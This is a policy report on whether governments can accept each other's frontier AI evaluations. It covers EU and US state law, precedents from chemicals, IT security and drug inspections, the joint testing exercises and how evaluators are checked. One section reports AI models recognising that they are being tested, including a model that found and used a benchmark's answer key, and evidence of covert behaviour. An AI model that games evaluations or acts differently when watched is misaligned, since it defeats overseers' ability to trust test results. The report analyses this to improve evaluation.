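Part of this chain already exists for AI. The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and accredited certifiers audit companies against it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had such a certificate. A regulator in another country can find out who accredited the certifier and whether that accreditor has passed an examination by its peers. The certificate shows that a company has a working management system, but not whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen. No accreditor can confirm that a laboratory is competent to test for that until someone has written down the test.

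### What Article 39 of the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act has one article on foreign testing bodies. A "notified body" is an organisation that an EU government has approved to check products against EU law before sale. The European Commission's *Article 39*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, allows a body from outside the EU to do this work on two conditions. The EU must have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the requirements of Article 31 or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Article 31 covers matters such as independence, competent staff, confidentiality and liability insurance.

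Article 39 says that a foreign body "may be authorised", so an agreement between governments doesn't approve any particular laboratory. An authorised body does the work of a notified body "under this Regulation", which means that it checks systems against European requirements. Article 39 allows equivalence only in the body's own qualifications. A system that meets American rules must still meet the European ones to benefit from it.

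*Recital 127* of the Act explains the legislators' purpose. It links the policy to the EU's WTO commitments and says the European Commission "should actively explore" international instruments, in particular mutual recognition agreements. It states the condition for foreign bodies more strictly than Article 39 does, since it mentions meeting the Act's requirements but not an equivalent level of compliance. A recital is a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own, so the more generous wording of Article 39, which is binding, should prevail.

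No mutual recognition agreement for AI appears to exist yet. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with the US, Japan, Australia and others, but they cover sectors such as telecoms equipment and medicines. Extending one to AI would require at least a new annex, and the Swiss dispute over medical devices suggests that the Commission may want something unrelated in exchange.

Even with an agreement, Northfield couldn't use Article 39 for its model. The Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure, meets the requirements in one section of Chapter III (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 39*). The duties on general-purpose models are in Chapter V. There the developer deals directly with the AI Office, so there is no notified body whose work a foreign one could take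 over.

Article 39 also has limited reach among high-risk systems, because the Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the systems it lists by use. Outside bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already required an outside check, such as many medical devices. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the assignment of these procedures affects the requirements on the bodies that carry them out. An "equivalent level of compliance" may therefore mean different things for different systems, and a negotiator would have to settle the meaning for each.

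Foreign evidence about a general-purpose model can still reach the EU's AI Office by a less formal route. Under the European code, an evaluator's independence depends on its ties to the developer, not its nationality. Northfield could hire a British firm, or ask CAISI to test the model, and include the results in its Model Report. The AI Office would then decide for itself how much weight to give them. This is a form of reliance, and it requires no agreement with the British or American government.

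### Deemed compliance in California and New York

California's SB 53 contains a deemed-compliance clause for only one duty, reporting critical safety incidents. Under the section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer declares to the Office that it intends to use the designated document, the Office deems the developer compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

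Suppose the Department of Commerce publishes guidance that tells developers to report such incidents within 10 days, California designates it, and Northfield opts in by declaring its intent to comply. Northfield's staff then discover a qualifying incident and report it on day 12. If Northfield had not opted in, the report would have met California's own 15-day limit. But a developer that has opted in violates state law if it misses the federal standard, so California could now penalize Northfield for missing a deadline that was voluntary under the federal guidance.

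New York copied most of this clause, and the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets almost the same conditions for designation. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a developer that takes the federal route must also send New York a copy of each federal report at the same time. The Californian section has no such requirement, although Cooley describes New York's mechanism as mirroring California's. The designated rule need not provide for any report to the state, so California could receive no direct notice of an incident at a company in San Francisco.

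Northfield could not use the 10-day guidance in New York, where the limit is 72 hours, because a 10-day rule is neither equivalent nor stricter. It would need the ordinary route for New York and the federal route for the other state. The conditions in both acts are sensible, but "substantially equivalent" means something different in each because the local rules differ.

California doesn't appear to have designated anything so far, and New York's act isn't yet in force. Neither clause allows a state to designate a foreign rule, so a report to the AI Office under the European code, however detailed, can't replace one to California. The clauses also don't cover the framework, the transparency report or the summaries of internal risk assessments.

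OpenAI had asked for something much broader. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, sent California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a letter on 11 August 2025 titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. It proposed that the state consider developers compliant with its requirements when they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" like the European code, or enter into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The next day, OpenAI (2025) presented the letter as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules, with about 1,000 bills moving through legislatures that year.

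Lehane's best argument is that a federal agency is better placed than a state to run tests that require national security expertise and sensitive information. Duplicate paperwork is also a burden, and California would lose little by dropping its own form if it received the same evidence another way.

But under the proposal, a company that signed the European code and then neglected it could still have counted as compliant in California, at least as the letter was worded. California would have given the code more legal weight than the EU does, because even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Californians would also have lost access to the full frameworks they can now read, because the European code requires companies to publish much less.

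An agreement with CAISI is an even weaker substitute. It commits a company to cooperate on tests, mostly of abilities that matter to national security, and a state official may never see the terms or the results. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter. The law's designation clause moves slightly in the direction OpenAI wanted, but whether it applies depends on what the rule says and how the company behaves. The documents don't show whether the letter influenced the clause.

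### How chemical tests became acceptable abroad

No recognition system exists yet for frontier evaluations, so the best evidence on what such a system needs comes from other industries. The most successful system covers chemicals. Under the OECD Council's 1981 decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data, a member country must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice.

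The roughly 150 guidelines are very specific. In the standard test of whether a chemical poisons fish, the laboratory exposes at least seven fish to each of five or more concentrations for 96 hours and calculates the concentration that would kill half of them. The test is invalid if more than a tenth of the fish kept in clean water die. A Canadian regulator reading a result from a Japanese laboratory therefore knows what the laboratory did and what would have invalidated the result.

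The rules on laboratory practice were a response to fraud uncovered in the 1970s, when US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest toxicology laboratories, had fabricated data on a huge scale. Laboratories now put a study director in charge of each study, keep the raw data, and have staff outside the study check the work. Since 1989 OECD countries have also been committed to running national programmes that inspect laboratories and audit finished studies. Teams from other countries examine those programmes roughly once a decade.

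Governments in this system must accept each other's test data, but they still make their own decisions about the chemical. Canada can't demand that the Japanese company repeat the fish test, but it can reach its own view of how dangerous the chemical is, ask for a different test, or ban the substance. The OECD opened the system to non-members in 1997, and India, Brazil and South Africa are among those that have joined. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals programme, with this system at the core, saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

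### Why governments lowered the ceiling on IT security certificates

IT security is a closer match for AI because its testers look for weaknesses in software that somebody may attack. In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US agreed to recognise each other's certificates under the Common Criteria, a shared method for evaluating security products such as firewalls and smart cards. The arrangement has since grown to about 30 countries.

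The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. At level 2, they test the product with some information about its design. At level 4, they also study the design in detail and review part of the source code. Level 7 requires mathematical proof.

At first the members recognised certificates up to level 4. In a revised arrangement in 2014, they lowered the general limit to level 2, with a transition period, so they could be more confident in the certificates they recognised. They would recognise higher levels only where experts from several countries had written joint requirements for that type of product. Without shared requirements, evaluators in different countries could judge products differently at the deeper levels, and a level 4 certificate from one country might not match one from another. A smaller group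 of European countries, which knew each other's evaluators well, continued to recognise far higher levels for products such as smart cards.

Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other members must observe its certification body during real evaluations, and they return every few years to check it again. Evaluation laboratories normally need accreditation. Other countries join only as "consuming" members, which recognise certificates but do not issue them.

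The arrangement also has an explicit security exception, which lets a government decline to recognise a certificate when it wants the product to protect classified information. This covers some of the most sensitive purchases a government makes, but the arrangement still works because most firewalls are never used for that purpose.

### How the EU and US learned to use each other's factory inspections

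Medicine-factory inspections took the longest to recognize, although both sides were rich, friendly and experienced at inspecting factories. Their 1998 agreement allowed three years for establishing equivalence, but the US did not finish in that time.

The second attempt began in 2014, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started observing European authorities' audits of one another. It also reviewed individual countries' laws, inspection reports and training. The FDA had approved eight of the 28 national authorities when the new terms took effect on 1 November 2017, and approving the other 20 took another 20 months. Because the FDA approved authorities separately, American importers knew exactly which countries' reports it would use, and no country had to wait for the slowest.

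The two sides also limited the agreement to products they were ready to cover, excluding human blood, plasma and tissues and postponing a decision on vaccines. From July 2019, European importers no longer had to retest batches of American medicines covered by the agreement if the manufacturer had already tested them in the US.

The two sides' procedures could differ, unlike those in the fish test, but the approach depended on both having detailed written rules for running a clean and well-documented factory. An inspector who finds mould in a sterile room can explain to a colleague abroad why it matters without a theory of equivalence.

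### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

Frontier AI has the beginnings of a shared testing method. Among recent developments, Qiao and colleagues list joint tests run by the international network of AI safety institutes and the areas of consensus it published in February 2026 on how to carry out automated evaluations. But frontier AI has no equivalent of the fish test, with a fixed procedure and a rule for discarding an invalid result. Until it has one, a mutual recognition agreement would oblige countries to accept test results without knowing whether they measure the same thing.

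Checks on the testers are less developed. The accreditation chain could in principle cover AI laboratories, and the FDA's work on 28 inspectorates shows that governments can check each other directly, but neither approach has been used for dangerous-capability tests. No foreign team certifies that the British institute or CAISI is competent, so their reputations depend on their published work and on who has worked with them. That may be enough for reliance, but it is a weak basis for a treaty, which has to last through changes of staff and government.

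A ceiling on assurance would be fairly easy to adopt. Brundage and colleagues' four levels could serve as a starting point, though they would need tighter definitions. Governments might at first agree to accept only plain facts, for example that a named evaluator tested version 4.1 of a model for 20 days with its safeguards off and obtained certain scores. Each government would then decide for itself whether the model was safe enough. Drug inspectors do something similar, and the Common Criteria members' experience suggests that it is better to start with a low ceiling than to set a high one and later reduce it.

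A security exception is also easy to write, and every government would insist on one, but it would exclude more from an agreement on AI evaluations than from one on firewalls. Classified uses are a small part of the firewall market, whereas tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking are the most important part of a frontier evaluation. If each country could withhold the results of those tests, the agreement might work well only for less important results.

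AI models also change faster than anything covered by the three precedents. A chemical's structure does not change. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a specified version of a product, with a lighter procedure for minor changes. But a developer might release several versions of an AI model in the time a typical Common Criteria evaluation takes. An AI agreement would need its own rule on which updates require a new test, or certificates would go out of date before the second country had read them.

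The comparison of 24 countries by Qiao and colleagues is weak evidence that recognition is already fairly common. They find that fewer than 30%, so at most seven, have relatively stable arrangements for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity". But that indicator combines three subjects, and the scoring gives recognition hardly any weight. A country that rejects every foreign certificate could still reach the second-highest tier, which is enough to count as stable, if it has taken part in a cross-border AI investigation, has ruled on a foreign AI provider, and has either a channel for cross-border complaints or a system for reviewing foreign services.

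The indicator's only item on recognition of certification is whether the national accreditation body has signed an ILAC or IAF arrangement. Those arrangements cover laboratories and certifiers in general and long predate frontier AI. Only the top tier requires a signature, and a country with a signature and nothing else would be in the bottom tier. The figure therefore mostly measures enforcement, and quoting it as the share of countries that accept each other's AI certificates would be misleading. That share may well be zero for frontier models.

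For the use of test results, Qiao and colleagues recommend that governments start with exchanges about methods and joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition". Many of the governments that might follow this advice have no testing institute and would have nothing to offer in a reciprocal deal. They could take a role like that of the Common Criteria's consuming members. Norway or Sierra Leone, for example, could accept results from institutes that had passed their peers' checks, keep the right to refuse any result, and put off building its own laboratory, perhaps indefinitely.

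## Whether a test result means the same thing in another country

Before accepting test results from another country's institute, officials in Norway or Sierra Leone would need to know what the institute had measured. For a chemical, the OECD's fish guideline specifies this. In an AI evaluation, the testing laboratories make most of the choices themselves, and two laboratories can test models that have the same name but behave differently.

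### What a score depends on

Developers update their models often, and several cloud companies may offer the same model. One company may compress it to save money, or limit how much text it can read at once. Providers can therefore serve the same model "with materially different capabilities", according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes.

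The developer also decides what access testers get. Testers who can only send prompts and read answers can't examine the model's internal workings, and they can test it without safeguards only if the developer supplies such a version. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay by a US non-profit that promotes independent verification, argues that access shapes the whole method. A test with safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while a test with them off measures what someone who stole the model could get.

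The wording of prompts can change a test result substantially. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured how readily a model flatters its users and found a gap of 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. Scores also depend on which tools the model can use, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. A translated test may be harder or easier than the original. If another AI model grades the answers, its mistakes affect the score too.

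Small samples add uncertainty even when two laboratories agree on all of this. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. With a different set of similar questions, its score could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87% might be no better.

Suppose laboratories in Oslo and Seoul test Northfield's model on the same 100 hacking tasks. With its safeguards off, the model always solves 30 tasks, never solves another 30, and has a one in four chance of solving each of the other 40 per attempt. The Oslo laboratory wants to know what an ordinary customer could do, so it leaves the safeguards on and allows one attempt per task. Without safeguards, the expected score would be 30 + 40 × 0.25 = 40. The safeguards block a quarter of the tasks of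 each kind, which lowers the expected score to 30.

The testers in Seoul want to know what a determined attacker could do, so they switch the safeguards off, allow five attempts at each task and count it as solved if any attempt works. The chance of failing one of the 40 uncertain tasks five times in a row is 0.75⁵, or about 0.237, so the model should solve about 76.3% of them. The model's expected score is 30 + 40 × 0.763, or roughly 61.

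Both laboratories did competent work, but one score is twice the other. If Northfield's framework requires extra protection for any model that scores above 50%, only Seoul's result triggers it. A regulator in a third country who saw only the two percentages might reasonably suspect that one laboratory had made a mistake.

### What the joint tests found

Nine countries and the EU belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024. In late 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have published three joint testing exercises.

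The US, the UK and Singapore led a pilot test of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that members ran the test on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The lessons they published were mostly about how to run such tests rather than the model.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). It tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also contributed (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). In Kiswahili,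 models sometimes gave partial harmful instructions along with a disclaimer. A grader who looked mainly for a disclaimer could pass an answer that a grader who read the instructions would fail.

The largest exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents and involved every member except the US. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the aim was to learn about methods, not to rate the models, which the paper identifies only by letter.

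Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English, translated them into eight other languages and gave them to two agents. Model A was large, with closed weights, and Model B was smaller, with open weights. An agent passed an openly malicious task only if it refused outright. People fluent in each language and two other AI models judged the results.

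Model A passed about 57% of the tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that its safeguards are weaker in Farsi, because the Canadian team that studied the Farsi results found that the agents' tools also failed more often in that language. Agents that began a harmful task often completed it in English but only part of it in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A regulator in a Farsi-speaking country would therefore need to know how often the agent refused a task and how often it was unable to do it, which the pass rate alone doesn't show.

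The AI judges were less reliable in some languages than others. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a regulator in Nairobi has good reason to trust a machine-graded Kiswahili score less than the English score from the same test.

The human annotators also disagreed, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Countries with different privacy laws might legitimately give different answers. Even in English, the report gives two overall pass rates for Model A, 57% in its chapter on Farsi and 60% in its chapter on French.

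The UK led the part on hacking. Along with Australia and the EU AI Office, it tested two openly released models, E and F, on tasks from two benchmarks, 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. They changed one setting at a time, such as the prompt, the available tools, the amount of text the agent could process or the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is.

The benchmark made the biggest difference, because both models did much worse on Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, although the testers tried only two variations of each. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) added almost no successes. That finding may not hold for stronger models, and the network's later guidance links to British work in which higher limits did raise success rates on hacking tasks.

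One of the two models performed worse at a higher temperature. The report's detailed results identify it as Model E, but the summary of key findings names Model F. The detailed results are more convincing because they include the measurements, so an official who read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

The hacking tests also show that the gap between Oslo and Seoul is realistic. Each model got ten attempts at each Intercode task. Of the 79 tasks, Model E solved 39 on some attempts but not others, and Model F solved 45 this inconsistently. A laboratory that counted a task as solved after any success would therefore report a much higher score than one that averaged across attempts. Faults in the test environments, such as missing files, may also have lowered the scores. An automated search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13%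 of Model E's.

Seah and colleagues recommend that testers try out settings on a few tasks for each model, set the text limit beyond the point where more text stops helping, and check that every task is solvable. These steps are sensible for testers, but a regulator also needs to know how far apart two institutes' scores are likely to be. A ring test, which is common for chemical methods, would help to estimate that difference. Several institutes would separately test the same model using the same instructions, then compare scores. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no published joint exercise after the one on agents.

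### The network's guidance on good practice

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several areas where members agreed when they met in San Diego in December 2025. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of their results and state how uncertain they are. They should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to policymakers. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

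Many of the HAIP reports would not meet even these seemingly obvious principles. The American government opposes international regulation but is willing to support the principles, so it can apparently still agree with other countries on methods of measurement. CAISI (2026), the US testing centre, says that the preliminary consensus reflects many of its own efforts and that it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

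The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the document's guidance, evaluators comparing models should always score answers in the same way, but they needn't always use the same prompts and settings to produce them. Two laboratories that use identical prompts may still be making an unfair comparison, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is.

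Adjusting a prompt for each model creates another risk. If testers keep changing it until the model does well on particular questions, the score on those questions will be too high. The document advises testers to divide the questions into separate sets: a handful for exploring, perhaps 70% to 80% for tuning their settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the score they report. A foreign regulator doesn't need to know the questions to ask whether a laboratory did this.

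The document covers only automated tests, mainly of what a model can do, and assumes that the evaluator uses existing test material. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most problems specific to testing agents, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Regulators care a great deal about all of these, so the network's members have agreed least on the areas where shared methods would help most. The network plans to work on agents next.

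### Models that recognise a test

A test that follows all of this advice can still mislead if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. During BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of the questions that it was being tested. It then identified the test, found the answer key and used it.

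A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. Anthropic's researchers examined a model's internal activity and found patterns consistent with recognition on about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but experiments by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research suggest that recognition can change behaviour. The model they tested acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test.

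Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes against its developer in 5% of test runs, and the developer promises that the rate in use will stay below 10%. If other evidence suggests that testing lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, which breaks the promise even though the model passed the test.

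Averaging more runs doesn't solve this, which the paper proves with two hypothetical models. One behaves well in every test-like situation and badly in every ordinary one, while the other behaves well half the time in both. If testers mix the two situations equally and report only the average, both models score 50%. Testers have to report the results for each situation separately to see the difference.

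Working attack code proves that a model can write it, even if the model knew it was being tested. A low rate of deception in a test is much weaker evidence that the model rarely deceives users, because the model could suppress deception when it recognises a test. A model that fails to show a dangerous ability might also have held back.

A foreign regulator usually has to accept the weaker claims without checking them. The developer can study the model's internals and compare test results with real conversations, while the regulator may have only a report. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit in which testers present each task twice, once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work, then limit their safety claims to what the comparison supports. Outsiders could run this audit without access to the model's internals. But some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no ordinary version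 to compare with.

The network asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has noticed it is being tested, and warns that a lack of signs doesn't prove it hasn't noticed. In the July 2025 exercise, Model A seemed aware that its environment was simulated in at least two English tasks, and Model B in five. More realistic tools would help, but testers can't easily make a request to commit fraud look like routine work.

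### How evaluators could make their results more portable

Several proposals are meant to make evaluations more useful to people who didn't run them. They address different weaknesses, so a good report would probably draw on all of them.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a group of independent testing organisations. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators need at least the freedom to send the model whatever prompts they choose, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over their methods and conclusions, and they must be open about how they worked. If a report states that a test met AEF-1, a foreign regulator knows that the developer didn't write the conclusions, but an evaluator who meets these conditions can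 still design a poor test.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, sets out four criteria for judging a test. A test is internally valid if its score reflects the ability in question and not, for example, a missing file. It is externally valid if the result holds outside the laboratory, reproducible if someone who repeats it gets the same result, and portable if others can use it elsewhere. According to the network's document, the EU code of practice requires the first three. The document does not list portability among the code's requirements, although portability would matter most to regulators outside the EU.

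Repeating a test can also repeat its mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's results from those that add independent methods. If Seoul reruns Northfield's own test and gets the same score, it has shown that Northfield reported the score honestly. A different test of the same ability would be better evidence of whether the model has that ability.

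Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits, based on how much the auditor took on trust. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and level 2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. A level 2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines more of the organisation, so a regulator could give a level 2 report more weight without knowing the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. This would help a regulator abroad, who may not hear that Northfield has changed its model.

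A safety case is a structured argument that connects test results to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates with three parts: a claim, evidence and an argument. Northfield might claim that its model can't help a novice break into a hospital network. Its evidence might be that novices who used the model failed in 50 trials. The argument would explain why the novices, network and time limit in those trials are a fair guide to the real world.

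A Norwegian official using such a template could accept the evidence but reject the argument, perhaps because Norwegian hospitals use older software than the trials did. Lee and colleagues also suggest a registry where agencies could share verified safety cases. They admit that AI is harder to fit into the template than an aircraft, because people discover a model's abilities after training and its supplier may update it without notice. A template can also make a weak argument look tidy, so somebody still has to check the reasoning.

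Joel Christoph proposes that regulators agree only on the minimum contents of a report, which is the least ambitious proposal and probably the easiest to adopt. The table shows fields based mainly on guidance from the network and the Canadian institute, filled in for Oslo and Seoul.

| Field | Oslo | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | What an ordinary customer could do | What a determined attacker could do |
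| **Model and provider** | Version 4.1, from Northfield | Version 4.1, from Northfield |
| **Access** | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers, on a version without safeguards |
| **Safeguards** | On | Off |
| **Prompts, tools and settings** | Standard prompt, Python, temperature 0.7 | Same |
| **Attempts** | One | Five; any success counts |
| **Language** | English | English |
| **Test material** | 100 unpublished tasks | Same |
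| **Grading** | Software checks each answer | Same |
| **Score and 95% interval** | 30% (22% to 40%) | 61% (51% to 70%) |
| **Signs of test recognition** | None in transcripts | Model mentioned a test in 6 of 500 runs |
| **Known limits** | No test of attacks on the safeguards | No test of the safeguards |
| **Evaluator and funding** | Government institute, public money | Private firm, paid by Northfield |
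| **Withheld** | Text of the tasks | Text of the tasks |
| **Lapses when** | Model or safeguards change | Model changes |

The intervals don't overlap, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the gap. The likely causes are the safeguards and the number of attempts. A regulator in Ottawa could ask Seoul for its full logs, which the network advises evaluators to keep. Counting only one attempt per task would give a score of about 40%, so the extra attempts account for around 21 of the 31 percentage points and the safeguards for the other 10.

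Laboratories often have to keep the text of the tasks private, but the Canadian institute suggests that evaluators still describe how they built and checked such material. The Paris Call's planned repository could hold the reports.

### Whether a common format would freeze poor methods

People who test models have reason to worry about any fixed report format, because methods are changing fast. A form from 2024 might have had no space for the tools agents use or for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. Once governments put a form into law, companies may design their tests to fill it in and stop looking for better tests. The Canadian institute favours more alignment but warns that an overly rigid approach could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Participants at the San Diego meeting didn't agree on how flexible report templates should be.

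The main reply is that governments can standardise how tests are reported without standardising the tests themselves. Oslo and Seoul used different methods but reported them under the same headings. A laboratory that invents a new way to test hacking skills can use those headings too, which will make it easier for readers to judge whether the new method is better. Scientific journals similarly require authors to describe their methods but let them choose which methods to use.

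This reply is convincing for fields that record facts, such as the model's version or the number of attempts, which evaluators will probably need to report whatever methods they use. It is less convincing for the score. If the form requires a percentage, evaluators may prefer tests that produce one over, say, a month of open-ended work by a hacking expert. The network's document describes a similar danger with automated grading, where evaluators may choose to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

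Governments could reduce the danger by requiring a short list of factual fields, letting evaluators present their findings in any suitable form, and setting a date to review the list. They could start from CAISI's existing report template. Testers would lose little freedom, and foreign regulators could learn from the report whether the safeguards were on during testing, without having to ask the laboratory.

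Another approach is for one body to test every model in the same way. The US standards agency NIST launched such a programme in July 2026. According to ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates US standards work, developers submit models, and NIST tests them on the same unseen data with the same metrics and publishes the results. This makes the scores much easier to compare, but only for developers that take part and for questions NIST chooses to ask, which may not include how a model behaves in Kiswahili.

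### Who would check the evaluators, and how few there are

A complete report is of limited use if its writers are incompetent. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with different tiers and endorsements for specialities. They also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. Paskov and colleagues propose that an EU taskforce vet and approve outside evaluators.

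None of these arrangements is in place for frontier evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) examines how governments might designate private bodies to verify AI systems and describes that regime as "nascent". Nobody accredits evaluators, so there is no official register from which to count them.

The joint exercises give some idea of how few public bodies can do this work. Nine members took part in the exercise on agents, but Adan and colleagues found published records of only six running models, namely Singapore, the UK, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Canada is wealthy but has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, so lack of money isn't the only reason some members don't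 run them. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

Adan and colleagues also looked at twelve African evaluation projects. Eight were evaluations with an African evaluator, and none documented all of AEF-1's conditions, although Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Most depended on grants or free computing credits that would run out. A team in that position might produce one good report and then be unable to test the next version of the model.

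The shortage makes accreditation harder to set up, because many of the people qualified to examine an evaluator work for another evaluator or for a developer. A standard strict enough to be useful to a foreign regulator might leave most countries with nobody to hire. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly "without compromising quality", which will be difficult while so few people can train new ones.

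According to UK AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to ask first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. It then suggests running a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. An official with a foreign report could start with the same questions. If no plausible score would change the decision, the country can save its few evaluators for another model.

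## How secrecy and disclosure rules stop evidence from crossing borders

The laboratories in Oslo and Seoul withheld only the text of their hacking tasks, so a regulator in Ottawa could still work out why their scores differed. Many evaluators have to withhold far more, and in some cases the law stops them from sending a report abroad even when the developer wants the foreign regulator to have it.

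Four kinds of law can stop evidence from crossing borders. Officials and companies tend to call all of them "confidentiality", but which one applies determines who can give permission to share the evidence.

| Obstacle | Main legal source | What it blocks | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade secrets** | EU Trade Secrets Directive; US Defend Trade Secrets Act (both 2016) | Use or disclosure of valuable information that a company keeps secret | The company, by consenting |
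| **National security classification** | In the US, Executive Order 13526 | Access by anyone without clearance, including most foreign officials | The government that classified the information |
| **Export control** | US Export Control Reform Act (2018) and the regulations under it | Transfer of controlled technology abroad or to foreign nationals | The US Department of Commerce, by granting a licence or ending the control |
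| **Limits on regulators** | Article 78 of the EU AI Act; US Trade Secrets Act; parts of SB 53 | A regulator's passing on what a company gave it | The legislature, or regulators themselves where the law lets them make an arrangement |

Trade secret law is the easiest secrecy rule to overcome, since the company can agree to share. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, such as the method for training a model. The company can sue people who misuse that information, but can seldom refuse a regulator with legal power to demand documents. The AI Office can therefore see Northfield's training methods, while a regulator in Sierra Leone without that power can only ask. The company also decides, at least at first, what to call a trade secret.

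The developer's consent makes no difference when information is classified. *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a Justice Department summary of an unrelated case, describes a typical example in which an intelligence office withheld records on the ground that it had classified them under Executive Order 13526. That order covers information the government produces or controls, so Northfield's own hacking tests don't become classified just because of their subject. But if the National Security Agency (NSA) tested the model on classified tasks, Northfield could need the agency's permission to tell anyone the score. Without it, Northfield would have to leave the score out of every foreign copy of its Model Report, including the one for the AI Office.

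Export controls can apply to technology that isn't secret. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence before a company sends a controlled technology abroad. Showing it to a foreign national inside the US counts as a "deemed export", so a Korean tester who flew to California to examine it could need a licence too.

### The American review and its unpublished rules

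The US government's review of frontier models has run into several of these obstacles at once. President Trump ordered the review on 2 June 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives several agencies 60 days to set up "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".

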